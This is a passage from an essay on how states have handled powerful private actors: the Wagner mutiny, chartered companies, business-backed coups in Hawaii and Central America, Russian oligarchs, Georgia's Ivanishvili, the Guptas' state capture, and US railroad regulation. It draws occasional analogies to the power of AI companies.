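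### The Wagner mutiny

In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a private Russian military company, turned on the state that had built it up. The businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin ran the company, which was founded in 2014. Russian law prohibited such companies, but Wagner let the government fight in Syria and several African countries while denying involvement. In Ukraine it grew to tens of thousands of men, many recruited from prisons. President Vladimir Putin later said the state had paid Wagner more than 86 billion rubles, about $1 billion, in one year.

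Prigozhin spent months accusing Russia's military leaders of incompetence. In June the Defense Ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. Prigozhin began a revolt on 23 June. His men occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don without a serious fight and sent a column toward Moscow, shooting down several military aircraft. Prigozhin called off the march about 200 kilometers from the capital, under a deal brokered by the president of Belarus. He died in a plane crash on 23 August. Western officials suspected the Kremlin of ordering his death, which it denied. The Defense Ministry took over much of Wagner's work in Africa.

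The outcome supports the view that the state prevails, since Putin stayed in power and Wagner lost its independence within months. Wagner was weak because it relied on the Defense Ministry for ammunition and money, and no important general or governor openly joined Prigozhin. But the attempt to bring Wagner under control set off the revolt, and for a day most of the regular forces in its path did little to stop it. The government had also waited until Wagner had tanks and experienced troops. If the government had acted two years earlier, Prigozhin would have had far less to fight with, but Putin would have had to give up a force he found useful.

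### Who was protected

States ended private rule in all of these cases, but the record is weaker evidence than it looks because few of the companies could have resisted by force. Colley points out that many of the companies in *Outsourcing Empire* were tiny and short-lived. The Royal African Company, for example, lost six of every ten men it sent to Africa within a year of their arrival. The English and Dutch companies were strong enough to defeat states in Asia, but neither fought its home government. Wagner did fight its home government, but gave up within two days.

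Colley also doubts that armies are still the right measure. Phillips and Sharman reassure their readers that no company today owns aircraft carriers or armored divisions, but Colley replies that a company such as Huawei may not need them if its technology can control or disable other people's weapons. She offers no evidence that Huawei has done this, but her point applies to any AI company whose systems an army uses. It would be much harder for a state to judge a software supplier's military power than it was for Britain to count the East India Company's regiments.

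The home states protected themselves fairly well. Britain never lost control of its own territory to the East India Company, and it ended up with India. The company's shareholders also did well. The dividend guaranteed in 1833 paid them £630,000 a year, or about £25 million over 40 years, and the government then redeemed their stock for roughly another £12 million. Indian taxpayers bore this cost as well as the cost of suppressing the rebellion in India. The 50 million francs for Leopold, which the Belgian government described as a mark of gratitude, were likewise to come from the Congo.

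The people these companies governed had much less protection. British politicians cared about abuses in India, and Burke spent years pursuing Hastings, but Indians had no vote in Parliament and no shares in the Company. They still had no vote in Parliament after the Crown took over. Robins notes that Bengal suffered a famine at the start of British control and another near its end, in 1943. Countries that depend on a foreign AI company could have the same problem, because the company's home government might control the company and still use it against them.

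Britain kept the right to tax Bengal rather than returning it to the Mughal emperors, who had granted it to the East India Company in 1765. It exiled the last emperor to Burma in 1858, and India and Pakistan took over the taxation of Bengal in 1947.

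## Cases where private wealth took control of a government

The chartered companies eventually lost their powers to the states that had granted them. Other private owners have taken over existing governments, usually weak ones. These takeovers are the most direct evidence against the view that the state prevails, though in several of them the owners won with the help of another state's soldiers.

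### Hawaii's business elite and the US Marines

From 1876 a treaty let sugar growers in the independent kingdom of Hawaii sell in the United States without paying the tariff on foreign sugar, and sugar soon made up most of the kingdom's exports. In 1887 a group of mostly white businessmen, backed by an armed militia, forced King Kalākaua to sign a constitution that moved power to his cabinet and set a property requirement that kept most Native Hawaiians from voting for the upper house. In 1890 Congress removed the tariff on raw sugar from all countries and gave American growers a subsidy of two cents a pound. Hawaii's growers lost their advantage, and annexation by the United States was one way to get it back.

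In January 1893 Queen Liliʻuokalani planned a new constitution but dropped it when her ministers objected. Thirteen men, mostly foreigners or of foreign descent, still formed a "Committee of Safety" to overthrow her. President Grover Cleveland described the overthrow to Congress that December in his *Message Regarding Hawaiian Annexation*. The queen had at least 500 armed men and some artillery, while the committee had "neither a man nor a gun." The American minister in Honolulu, John Stevens, wanted annexation and ordered more than 160 marines ashore from a US warship. The committee panicked and asked him to wait a day, but he refused. The next afternoon the committee proclaimed a provisional government 76 yards from the marines, and Stevens recognized it within an hour. The queen surrendered under protest to the United States, expecting Washington to reinstate her.

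Sanford Dole, the head of the new government, wrote to Stevens that day. He admitted that he did not yet hold the police station and asked for the American commander to take charge of the new government's forces. The U.S. State Department published the letter.

Cleveland, who became president two months after the coup, withdrew the annexation treaty his predecessor had sent to the Senate. He concluded that the coup would have failed without American troops. He asked Dole to restore the queen, but Dole refused. Cleveland would not use force without approval from Congress, which never gave it. In 1894, after Dole's refusal, a Senate committee led by a supporter of annexation cleared Stevens's troops of blame.

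Dole's government declared a republic in July 1894, with voting rules that excluded most of the population. It put down a royalist uprising in 1895 and imprisoned the queen. More than 21,000 Native Hawaiians signed petitions against annexation in 1897 and helped stop a second treaty. But in 1898, during the war with Spain, Congress annexed the islands by a resolution that needed only a simple majority in each house. Dole became the first governor. Congress apologized a century after the coup, in a resolution described in the Senate Committee on Indian Affairs' *Acknowledging the 100th Anniversary of the January 17, 1893 Overthrow* (1993).

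For more than five years, a small business elite held final authority over a country, which is the fifth level of private power. This elite was not a single company, and the sugar industry was not united behind it. Claus Spreckels, the richest of the sugar magnates, opposed annexation because American law would have kept planters from bringing in contract laborers from Asia. The coup is good evidence that a weak state can lose to private wealth, but the committee could not have faced the queen's soldiers alone, so it is weak evidence that wealth can win without another state's support.

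Cleveland's failure is harder to reconcile with the view that the state would prevail. He led a far stronger country and thought the takeover was wrong, and U.S. troops had made it possible, but he could not reverse it without a fight that few Americans wanted.

### Bananas and coups in Honduras and Guatemala

In Honduras, the American banana trader Samuel Zemurray defeated his own government's policy. Honduras owed foreign creditors many times its yearly revenue, and the US secretary of state, Philander Knox, had arranged for J. P. Morgan's bank to refinance the debt. In return, the bankers would have controlled the collection of customs duties. This threatened Zemurray, who relied on importing railroad equipment duty-free.

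Zemurray paid for a ship, weapons and mercenaries for Manuel Bonilla, a former president of Honduras. Bonilla's men slipped away from federal agents who were watching them in New Orleans at the end of 1910, and captured the port of La Ceiba in January 1911. The Honduran congress rejected the Morgan loan, and the president agreed to step down in talks that American officials mediated. Bonilla won the next election, and his government gave Zemurray land and tax exemptions. In 1929 Zemurray sold his company, Cuyamel, to its larger competitor, the United Fruit Company, which he later ran.

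Zemurray chose Honduras's president, a clear case of capturing officials, though he did not rule the country himself. The United States could have stopped him once its navy was on the coast. It accepted Bonilla because it cared more about order in Honduras than about the loan, and Hondurans had to live with the result. Even a powerful state may let a private actor win if the matter seems too small to fight over.

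United Fruit had a much stronger position in Guatemala. According to Visualizing the Americas' *Destroying Democracy*, President Manuel Estrada Cabrera, who ruled from 1898 to 1920, invited it to build the country's railroads, telegraph lines and ports. In 1952 President Jacobo Arbenz began a land reform that took large areas of unused land from the company. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2004), the government offered about $600,000 in compensation, based on the values United Fruit had declared to keep its taxes low. The US government demanded nearly $16 million on the company's behalf.

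In June 1954 Carlos Castillo Armas invaded from Honduras with a few hundred men whom the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had armed and supported. The Guatemalan army refused to fight and demanded that Arbenz resign, which he did on 27 June. Castillo Armas took power and returned United Fruit's land.

Historians disagree about how much United Fruit mattered to the coup. *Destroying Democracy* holds that the coup took place at the company's behest. The journalists Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer argued in *Bitter Fruit* (1982) that the company's role was decisive because its publicity campaign had exaggerated the Communist threat. The Foreign Service Journal notes that the company's shareholders included the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, and his brother John Foster, the secretary of state.

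The historian Stephen Streeter, reviewing this debate for History Cooperative, finds that later archival research supports the opposite view. Piero Gleijeses interviewed leading Guatemalan Communists and concluded that American officials had understood Arbenz's sympathies fairly well. The officials feared that the land reform would help the Communists organize peasants, and considered the company's losses secondary. One former party leader told Gleijeses that Washington would have overthrown them "even if we had grown no bananas." The CIA also declined to back one candidate to lead the invasion because he was United Fruit's lawyer.

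Streeter adds that right after the coup the Eisenhower administration let the Justice Department proceed with a long-delayed antitrust suit against United Fruit. The suit weakened the company's monopoly, and in a 1958 settlement United Fruit agreed to create a competitor out of part of its own business. A government acting on the company's orders probably would not have done this. The evidence is incomplete, because United Fruit never opened its archives and some government records are still secret. But the coup is better evidence that a strong state pursued its own aims, in ways that suited United Fruit, than that the company controlled the government.

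### Russia's bankers and their defeat

In Russia, private owners gained great influence over a nuclear-armed state, and the state later crushed those who would not submit. In 1995, Boris Yeltsin's government was desperate for money. It had planned to raise about $1.9 billion that year by selling state companies but had raised only $36 million by September. The banker Vladimir Potanin proposed what became known as "loans for shares."

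Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, explains how the scheme worked:

1. Selected businessmen lent the government about $800 million in all and received shares in 12 large companies as security.
2. If the government did not repay the loans by September 1996, the lenders could auction the shares and keep 30% of any profit.
3. The government did not repay, and the lenders usually sold the shares to themselves.

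The auctions were rigged. In the remote Siberian town of Surgut, the airport closed on the day of the bidding, and the oil company's own pension fund won. The Moscow Times reported that a group including Stolichny Bank won the right to a stake in the oil company Sibneft with $100.3 million, while a rival group including the bank Menatep offered $100.1 million. Each bank had guaranteed the rival group's bid. Alfred Kokh, the official in charge, wanted to fill the treasury, and he defended the sales in The Moscow Times' *Auction Chief* by saying he did not think competition was "an end in itself."

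The timing also gave the lenders a reason to want Yeltsin reelected, because his Communist opponent, Gennady Zyuganov, would probably have canceled the deals before the lenders could take ownership. Businessmen controlled two of the main television channels and used them to support Yeltsin, who came from far behind to win in July 1996. Potanin then joined the government as a deputy prime minister. Anatoly Chubais, the minister who ran the privatization program, later said that the Communists would have won without these deals, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016).

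Treisman doubts that the deals were necessary, because the tycoons had plenty of other reasons to fear a Communist government. Vladimir Gusinsky won nothing in the auctions, but his channel, NTV, still supported Yeltsin. Treisman also rejects the boast of another tycoon, Boris Berezovsky, that seven bankers controlled half the Russian economy. The bankers' main industrial companies had revenues equal to about 6% of GDP, and he thinks even a generous estimate would not exceed 15%. The managers who already ran two of the oil companies got larger discounts than the famous bankers, about $542 million compared with $185 million.

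The bankers could not always get their way either. In 1997 the government held an honest auction for a stake in a telephone company, and Gusinsky lost. He and Berezovsky then used their newspapers and television channels to attack the ministers responsible. They had captured some officials and influenced an election, but they did not rule Russia.

Vladimir Putin became president in 2000. Gusinsky and Berezovsky soon fled abroad, and a state-controlled company took over NTV. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who had acquired the oil company Yukos through loans for shares, stayed and funded opposition parties. He was the richest man in Russia, and Yukos was worth about $33 billion in 2003. That October the government arrested him. It then gave Yukos enormous tax bills and sold its main production unit, which the state oil company Rosneft then acquired. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, and Khodorkovsky spent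 ten years in prison.

The Russian case is among the best evidence for the view that the state would prevail over capital. The state took eight years to turn on Khodorkovsky, but only a few more to destroy his company. By 2003 rising oil prices had filled the treasury, so the government no longer needed the tycoons' loans. The tycoons had no soldiers, and their wealth consisted of shares and oil fields that Russian courts and police could take.

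The public gained little from Putin's victory over the tycoons. They were corrupt, but they had been a check on the president because some of them could pay for opposition parties or broadcast criticism. After their defeat, the remaining rich Russians learned to stay loyal, and Putin controlled national television as well as the police. The treasury did recover some of the oil wealth. But between 1999 and 2003, oil output had risen by 62% at the companies sold to the tycoons, compared with 15% at state-owned ones, so it is doubtful that state ownership left Russians better off.

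### Ivanishvili's Georgia

Bidzina Ivanishvili made his fortune in Russia in the 1990s and returned to Georgia, a country of fewer than four million people. In 2012 he paid for a new party, Georgian Dream, which won that year's parliamentary election. He stepped down as prime minister in 2013, after about a year, and has since governed through others. Several top officials had worked for him, including a prime minister, Irakli Garibashvili, and an interior minister who had run his security.

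His wealth was enormous relative to the country when he won power. It has since shrunk, while Georgia's economy has more than doubled.

| Date | Estimated fortune | Georgia's GDP | Fortune as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $6.4 billion (Forbes) | about $16 billion | about 40% |
| End of 2024 | $7.6 billion (Bloomberg) | $34.2 billion | 22% |
| End of 2025 | $3.6 billion (Bloomberg) | $38.1 billion | 9% |
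| March 2026 | $2.7 billion (Forbes) | $38.1 billion (2025) | 7% |

The Bloomberg estimates come from Taktakishvili (2025), in *Bidzina Ivanishvili’s Wealth Drops USD 4 BLN in One Year*, who links the fall to US sanctions. The latest GDP figures come from Geostat's *Gross Domestic Product of Georgia in 2025* (2026). Forbes and Bloomberg value assets differently, so part of the final drop may not be real. By March 2026 Ivanishvili was no longer the richest Georgian, according to OC Media's *Mikheil Lomtadze tops Forbes list of wealthiest Georgians, Ivanishvili in second place*.

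Ivanishvili's control of the government has nevertheless grown. The Rio Times' *Georgia Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (2026) reports that Georgian Dream holds 89 of 150 seats, and the party has asked the Constitutional Court to ban its five main rivals. Belansky's *The Georgian Dream is fading* (2026) reports that at least 90 political prisoners were in jail in November 2026. Prosecutions have also reached Ivanishvili's former allies. *Billionaire Ivanishvili turns against former proteges in Georgia* (2026) reports that Garibashvili, once his favored successor, received a five-year prison sentence in January after a plea deal over his finances.

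Ivanishvili needed a great deal of money to build a party and win an election, but he now has the police, the courts and the state budget on his side. Comparing a fortune with GDP can therefore mislead. A fortune worth 40% of US GDP would be about $12 trillion, more than 13 times Musk's in December 2026. The ratio gives some indication of how easily an owner could buy a way into power, but little indication of how easily anyone could remove that owner afterward.

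In Geotimes' *ირაკლი კობახიძე* (2026), the prime minister, Irakli Kobakhidze, presents Ivanishvili's role as normal politics, saying that Ivanishvili plays a very important part in political life and is officially the party's honorary chairman. Georgian Dream has real supporters and came to power in a fair election. But if a man with only an honorary post decides who governs and who goes to prison, he comes very close to holding final authority in practice.

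Belansky notes that observers still considered Georgia the leading democracy in the South Caucasus in 2018, six years after Ivanishvili's victory. In 2023 mass protests persuaded the government to withdraw a law against foreign-funded organizations, but it passed a similar law the next year despite more protests. Protests have continued almost without a break since late 2024, and JAMnews' *‘Georgia without Ivanishvili’* (2026) reports that the opposition began a new wave in October. Ivanishvili is still in control after 14 years. Among these cases, his is the clearest current exception to the rule that states subdue private power, because he now controls the institutions that would have to subdue him.

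### The Guptas in South Africa

South Africa's courts, press and ruling party eventually acted against the Guptas, a family that had captured much of the government. Judge Raymond Zondo, who led an inquiry into the Gupta brothers and President Zuma, concluded that "state capture has been established," as Engineering News' *Graft probe makes damning findings against top officials* reports. The Zondo Commission's *Part VI* found that the Guptas' network had targeted government departments and state companies from at least 2011.

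The method was to place friendly officials on the boards of state companies, which then awarded contracts to the Guptas or to firms that paid them kickbacks. At Eskom, the state electricity company, irregular contracts came to 14.7 billion rand, according to TechCentral. The commission also found that the family had used unlawful means and the proceeds of crime to buy a large coal mine. Zuma's son Duduzane indirectly owned almost 13% of the buyer, through his 45% share of a firm that held 28.5% of it.

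The commission counted more than 57 billion rand (about $3.6 billion) of tainted public spending, of which at least 15.5 billion rand went to the Guptas, as reported in the Mail & Guardian's *R57-billion* (2022). These figures leave out the later damage to Eskom and other state companies.

The Guptas also tried to gain control of the Treasury. *Zuma was at the Guptas' beck and call* (Davis, 2022) reports Zondo's finding that Zuma played a key role. In December 2015 Zuma replaced a respected finance minister with a little-known member of parliament. The currency fell sharply, business leaders and members of his own party protested, and Zuma backed down after four days. Fear of losing investment, which gives capital much of its power over governments, here helped to protect the Treasury from one wealthy family.

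An official ombudswoman published a damning report in 2016, which eventually forced Zuma to set up the commission. He appointed Zondo in January 2018, but his party, the African National Congress (ANC), made him resign a month later to limit the damage to itself, as the Malay Mail (2022) recounts. The Guptas had left the country and refused to testify. In 2023 a court in the United Arab Emirates refused to extradite two of the brothers.

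The check on the Guptas took about seven years and recovered only part of the money. Unlike the check in Russia, it did not leave one man in control. The ombudswoman, judges and journalists could investigate the president because he had never gained control of all of them, and the ANC still had to worry about elections.

### How many billionaires hold office

Famous cases don't show how often the very rich enter government. *Billionaire Politicians*, by Daniel Krcmaric, Stephen Nelson and Andrew Roberts, reports that 242 of 2,072 people on the Forbes list of billionaires, or 11.7%, had held or sought formal political office. All but eight of the 242 obtained a post. The sample came from the 2017 list, according to Good Authority, so it misses the newest AI fortunes. Oxfam has estimated that billionaires are 4,000 times more likely than ordinary people to hold political office, according to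 a January 2026 headline in Fortune.

Billionaires also won 158 of the 198 direct elections that Krcmaric and colleagues found, or 80%. They can pay for their own campaigns, and some own television stations or newspapers. But they can also wait for a race they expect to win, so the win rate does not show how much their money helped.

The differences between countries matter more for the dispute about state power:

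| Country or group | Share who held or sought office |
|---|---|
| China | 36.4% |
| Russia | 21.3% |
| United States | 3.7% |
| Germany | 3.4% |
| Japan | 0% |
| All autocracies | about 29% |
| All democracies | about 5% |

The study suggests that billionaires who hold office in autocracies are closer to being ruled by the government than to ruling it. China accounts for 116 of the 242 politicians, and almost all of them sat in national bodies that approve what the Communist Party has already decided. Without China, the worldwide share falls to about 7%. A seat brings useful contacts and demonstrates loyalty, which can offer protection, and the study cites Khodorkovsky's arrest to show why a rich person in an autocracy might want it. In a democracy, billionaires can usually get what they want more cheaply by funding candidates than by holding office, so the low American figure is not evidence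 that they lack influence there.

Several billionaires have led governments, including Silvio Berlusconi in Italy, Thaksin Shinawatra in Thailand and Sebastián Piñera in Chile. Piñera left at the end of each of his terms, Berlusconi resigned in 2011 during a debt crisis, and the Thai army overthrew Thaksin in 2006. All three gained the powers of their office but were also subject to its limits. Bidzina Ivanishvili has been more successful at removing those limits in Georgia.

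### What made the takeovers possible

No single weakness explains all six cases, but some weaknesses recur.

| Case | Shortage of money | Outside force | Split among the powerful | Owners' use of media | Main export |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, 1893 | Moderate | US Marines | Queen and her ministers | Minor | Sugar |
| Honduras, 1911 | Severe | Foreign mercenaries | President and former president | Minor | Bananas and silver |
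| Guatemala, 1954 | Not severe | CIA-backed invasion | President and army | Publicity in the United States | Coffee |
| Russia, 1995–96 | Severe | None | President and parliament | National television | Oil and gas |
| Georgia, 2012 | Not severe | None | President and former allies | A television channel | No dominant product |
| South Africa, 2011–18 | Not severe at first | None | Factions of the ANC | A newspaper and a television channel | No dominant product |

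When a government runs out of money, rich people can offer it theirs in exchange for something they want. Yeltsin's government handed over oil companies for $800 million, which Moscow could easily have raised ten years later. A government that relies on one product is vulnerable to the people who sell it. Those sellers also have a reason to seek control, because a foreign government can ruin them by changing a tariff. Ivanishvili and the Guptas gained control of governments that had not run out of money and did not rely on one product.

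Outside force mattered most where the owners removed a government by violence. The three governments that fell this way were small, and each lost to people who had brought soldiers or weapons from abroad. In Russia, Georgia and South Africa, the owners worked through elections and appointments, so they did not need to defeat the police or army, which continued to obey the government while its policies changed.

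Those in power were divided in every case, but this is a weak warning sign because most governments are divided most of the time. The six cases are also a biased sample, since they all involve owners who gained control or came close. A fair test would also have to count the many poor countries with one main export and a divided elite that have never lost their government to a company.

The United States today has few of these weaknesses. It can borrow huge sums, no foreign army could put a company in power in Washington, and its economy is very diverse. But it would develop one of these weaknesses if AI companies came to provide most of its tax revenue, as they do in Hadshar's story about Apex AI.

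## How the United States brought the railroads under regulation

The United States has depended on a powerful private industry before. After the Civil War, farmers and manufacturers across much of the country could sell their goods only if a railroad carried them. In 1888, Charles Eliot, the president of Harvard, observed that a modest-sized Boston railroad had three times as many employees as the state of Massachusetts (Glaeser and Shleifer, *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, 2001). It took governments about 35 years to bring the railroads under effective regulation, from the first state rate laws in the early 1870s to the Hepburn Act of 1906.

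### What the railroads controlled

Gordon explains in *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)* that governments encouraged the railroads with land grants and subsidies and left them essentially unregulated until the 1870s. The federal government alone gave them roughly 130 million acres, an area larger than California.

The railroads' main power was over prices. Several railroads competed for traffic between cities such as Chicago and New York, but often only one served the towns in between. According to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, the railroads also gave large shippers rebates that small farmers could not get. So a farmer in a town with one railroad might pay more than a big merchant whose goods traveled twice as far.

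The railroads gave free passes to legislators, judges and newspaper editors, which cost the companies almost nothing. In the Crédit Mobilier scandal, the men who controlled the Union Pacific, a railroad the government had subsidized, hired their own construction company at inflated prices. One of them, Congressman Oakes Ames, sold shares in that company to other members of Congress for much less than they were worth. A newspaper exposed the sales in 1872, and the House censured Ames and one colleague but expelled nobody. Corruption could be worse in state governments. Glaeser and Shleifer recount how Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould both bought judges and legislators in their fight over the Erie Railroad, which Gould won by paying larger bribes to more of the legislators.

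In California the Southern Pacific and its sister company, the Central Pacific, owned most of the track. Leland Stanford was president of the Central Pacific while he was governor in the 1860s. A new state constitution created an elected commission in 1879 to set railroad rates, but the railroad soon had a friendly majority on it. The Southern Pacific's political department also worked with both parties to choose candidates. Historians including William Deverell and Richard Orsi have argued that critics exaggerated the company's control. The Southern Pacific lost some important fights. In the 1890s it wanted the federal government to build Los Angeles's harbor at Santa Monica, where it controlled access to the shore, but the government chose San Pedro.

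### The first laws and the courts

Farmers' groups known as Granges helped elect the state legislatures that passed the first strict rate laws, the Granger laws, in Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin. *The Origins of State Railroad Regulation* notes that states had to consider whether regulation would discourage investors from building new lines. Wisconsin repealed its strict 1874 law within two years, after railroads had cut service and stopped building. This looks like the automatic punishment that Lindblom described, although the depression that began in 1873 would have stopped much of the construction anyway.

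The railroads also sued. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a case about grain warehouses, the Supreme Court ruled that a state could limit the prices of a private business on which the public depended, and it upheld the railroad laws in companion cases. But in the *Wabash* case of 1886, the Court took back much of that power by ruling that only Congress could regulate trade between states. Illinois had outlawed pricing like that of the Wabash railroad, which had charged 25 cents per hundred pounds to carry goods to New York from Gilman, Illinois, but only 15 cents from Peoria, 86 miles farther away.

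Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in February 1887. It required "reasonable and just" rates and banned rebates. It also banned pools, in which competing railroads divided up their traffic or earnings. A railroad could no longer charge more for a short trip than for a longer one on the same line under similar conditions. The act created the five-member Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to investigate complaints and issue orders. The maximum fine was $5,000 for each offense.

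The ICC could not enforce its own orders. The legal historian James Ely explains in Kearney, Speta and colleagues' *125 Years Since the Interstate Commerce Act* that the commission had to ask a court to enforce an order whenever a railroad refused to obey. Judges then let both sides introduce new evidence, as if the commission had never investigated. A Cincinnati buggy maker complained about its freight rates in October 1889 and did not get a final ruling until March 1896, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company v. Interstate Commerce Commission*.

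Two Supreme Court decisions in 1897 took away most of the commission's remaining power. The Court ruled that the ICC could reject an unreasonable rate but could not set a new one, so a railroad that lost a case could overcharge slightly less and wait for the next complaint. The Court also approved the practice of hearing new evidence, and it interpreted the short-haul rule so narrowly that railroads could usually avoid it. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in dissent that the ICC no longer had "authority to do anything of an effective character." The encyclopedia entry *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway* reports that the commission won only one appeal to the Supreme Court between 1897 and 1906.

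Ely holds Congress, rather than the judges, ultimately responsible for the ICC's lack of power over rates. The Court had said that Congress could grant this power, but Congress did nothing for nine years. Ely doubts that Congress was very serious about regulation. The commission had already satisfied the public demand for action, even though its supervision was mostly nominal.

### New laws and a breakup, 1903 to 1910

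The railroads supported the next law, the Elkins Act of 1903, because they wanted to stop paying rebates to their most powerful customers. The act punished shippers for accepting rebates as well as railroads for giving them.

Meanwhile, President Theodore Roosevelt's administration was suing the Northern Securities Company. J. P. Morgan and the railroad owners James J. Hill and E. H. Harriman had created this holding company in 1901 to combine the Northern Pacific and the Great Northern, two competing railroads in the Northwest. When the government announced its suit, Morgan went to the White House and suggested that his lawyer and the attorney general settle the matter, but Roosevelt refused. In 1904, the Supreme Court voted five to four to break up the company.

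The decision established that the government could undo a merger that the country's most powerful financier had arranged. But it had little effect on the owners' wealth or control of the railroads. Shareholders received stock in the two railroads, and Hill's group continued to run both.

The Hepburn Act of 1906 went further by letting the ICC set maximum rates after a complaint. The commission's orders now took effect unless a court suspended them, so railroads had to sue to stop an order, whereas before the commission had to sue to enforce one. The act also restricted free passes. The railroads campaigned hard against it, but only seven members of the House and three senators voted no. In 1910 the Supreme Court accepted that judges should not replace the commission's judgment with their own.

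The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 let the ICC suspend a proposed rate increase while it investigated, required the railroad to prove that the increase was reasonable, and restored the short-haul rule. In 1911 the commission used these powers to refuse large increases that railroads in the East and West had requested.

### California throws out the Southern Pacific's candidates

The Southern Pacific's influence in California depended heavily on party conventions, where a few hundred delegates chose the candidates. Reform-minded Republicans organized against the railroad in 1907, and in 1909 the legislature let voters choose the nominees directly. Hiram Johnson, a lawyer who had prosecuted corruption in San Francisco, won the Republican primary in 1910. He was elected governor after touring the state by car and promising to kick the Southern Pacific out of politics.

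In 1911 the legislature gave the railroad commission real control over rates and extended its authority to other utilities. In October voters approved constitutional amendments that gave women the vote and let voters propose laws, reject laws and remove officials, including judges. These changes came 32 years after California first created a railroad commission. The Southern Pacific remained large and profitable, but it could no longer count on choosing the people who regulated it.

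### Did the railroads want regulation?

In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the railroads wanted federal regulation and shaped it. Their pools kept collapsing because members cheated, and state legislatures were hostile, but a federal agency could stabilize prices and protect the companies from the states. Older accounts credited the railroads' customers, but disagreed about whether farmers, New York merchants or Pennsylvania's independent oil producers mattered most.

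The Elkins Act supports Kolko's argument. The 1887 act is harder for him to explain because it banned pools, which the railroads wanted the law to protect, and the Hepburn Act and the ICC's refusals in 1911 are even harder to explain. The historian Albro Martin later blamed the commission for keeping rates so low that the railroads could not attract enough investment.

Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1989) argue in *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* that the 1887 act served both some railroads and some shippers. Shippers in towns with only one railroad had the most influence in the House, and railroads had the most in the Senate. The House favored a bill by John Reagan of Texas that banned pools, restricted short-haul prices and left enforcement to the courts. The Senate preferred a milder bill by Shelby Cullom of Illinois that created a commission. Because either chamber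 could block the other, the final act combined the pooling ban and short-haul rule with a commission.

A railroad could gain from the short-haul rule. Suppose it carries 100 carloads at $10 each on a route where it has a monopoly, and 200 at $6 each on a longer route where it faces competition. If the rule leads it to charge $8 on both, it loses $200 on the short route and gains $400 on the long one, as long as it keeps its customers. Without the rule, competitors would take its long-haul traffic if it raised the price, but the rule gives them the same reason to raise theirs. The extra $400 from long-haul customers covers both the $200 that the monopoly customers save and the railroad's $200 net gain.

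*The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987) looked for this effect in monthly share returns around the *Wabash* decision and the ICC's first months. After adjusting for general market movements, it found that coal companies, which were major short-haul shippers, gained about 16%, and railroads gained about 6% on average. The gains were larger for railroads with more monopoly routes, as the example would predict. Whether a railroad belonged to a weak cartel made little difference, which counts against the idea that the act helped railroads mainly by strengthening cartels. But *Wabash* also freed the railroads from state laws, so some of their gain may not have come from federal regulation.

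The three economists tested their account of Congress by analyzing two House votes, using measures such as each area's railroad capital and farmland values. Poole and Rosenthal reran the analysis in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation* (1993). On the vote that chose Reagan's bill over Cullom's, by 134 to 104, the economic measures correctly classified 81% of members, while a measure based on each member's votes on all issues over a career correctly classified 92%. Members from the former Confederate states backed Reagan's bill by 57 to 4, and it would have failed without them.

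Poole and Rosenthal suggest that the South wanted regulation partly because northern investors increasingly owned its railroads. They also doubt that *Wabash* was decisive, since both chambers wanted some kind of law by 1886. Their results make it unlikely that the railroads simply wrote the act for themselves, but do not rule out economic motives, because a member of Congress who voted against big business on every issue may have been representing constituents who owed it money.

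### Why a large company may not fear a large fine

Glaeser and Shleifer offer a different explanation for the new regulatory agencies. They argue that lawsuits had controlled small firms fairly well, but large companies could afford to subvert the courts through bribery, intimidation or delay. Their 2003 model compares the cost of obeying the law with the cost of subverting it.

Suppose a small railroad can spend $10,000 on brakes that reduce the chance of a serious accident from 10% to 5%. An accident does $400,000 of damage, so the brakes prevent $20,000 of expected damage and are worth buying. The government can use a fine in three ways to persuade the railroad to buy them:

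- It can fine the railroad after every accident. The brakes make a fine 5 percentage points less likely, so it must be more than $10,000 / 0.05 = $200,000.
- It can fine the railroad only for accidents that happen without the brakes. Buying them removes a 10% chance of a fine, so $100,000 is enough.
- It can send inspectors and fine the railroad for missing brakes even if there is no accident. If inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing, $20,000 is enough.

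Suppose any railroad can escape a fine by spending $300,000 on subversion. It will do so if the fine is larger than that. A railroad ten times as large pays ten times as much for brakes, and its fines must also be ten times as large, but subversion still costs $300,000.

| Size of railroad | Fine after any accident | Fine for accidents without brakes | Fine after inspection | What works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
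| 1 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | All three |
| 10 | $2 million | $1 million | $200,000 | Inspection only |
| 100 | $20 million | $10 million | $2 million | None |

In the model, frequent inspections with modest penalties therefore work better than rare, enormous fines. A government can also make subversion harder by hiring professional officials and letting voters remove corrupt ones, as reformers did in California. Or it can make companies smaller, which would be a reason to break up a monopoly even if prices stayed the same. If officials are too weak for any of this, Glaeser and Shleifer think having no rule may be better than having one that companies will pay to evade.

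The last row of the table is the most relevant to AI companies, some of which are far larger than any railroad of the 1880s. A regulator must also know which precautions work and be able to see whether a company has taken them, which is easier with brakes than with AI.

The model may mislead because it assumes that a large company can subvert the law as easily as a small one, although large companies attract more attention from journalists, rivals and prosecutors. It may also understate how vulnerable regulators are. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* argues that neither courts nor agencies are better in general, because private interests can subvert both. In the 1880s the railroads themselves preferred a commission to rules that courts would enforce, which fits poorly with a theory in which commissions are harder to subvert.

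The early ICC also needed the courts to enforce its orders. Glaeser and Shleifer reply that a powerful regulator is harder to defeat in court than an injured individual, but the ICC's record after 1897 suggests that this was not yet true. Congress had written a vague law and the judges may have read it honestly, so the ICC's defeats are not evidence of corruption. Their model fits a later case better. In 1910 Congress created a special court to hear appeals from the commission, and in 1913 the Senate removed one of the court's judges for seeking favors from companies with cases before him.

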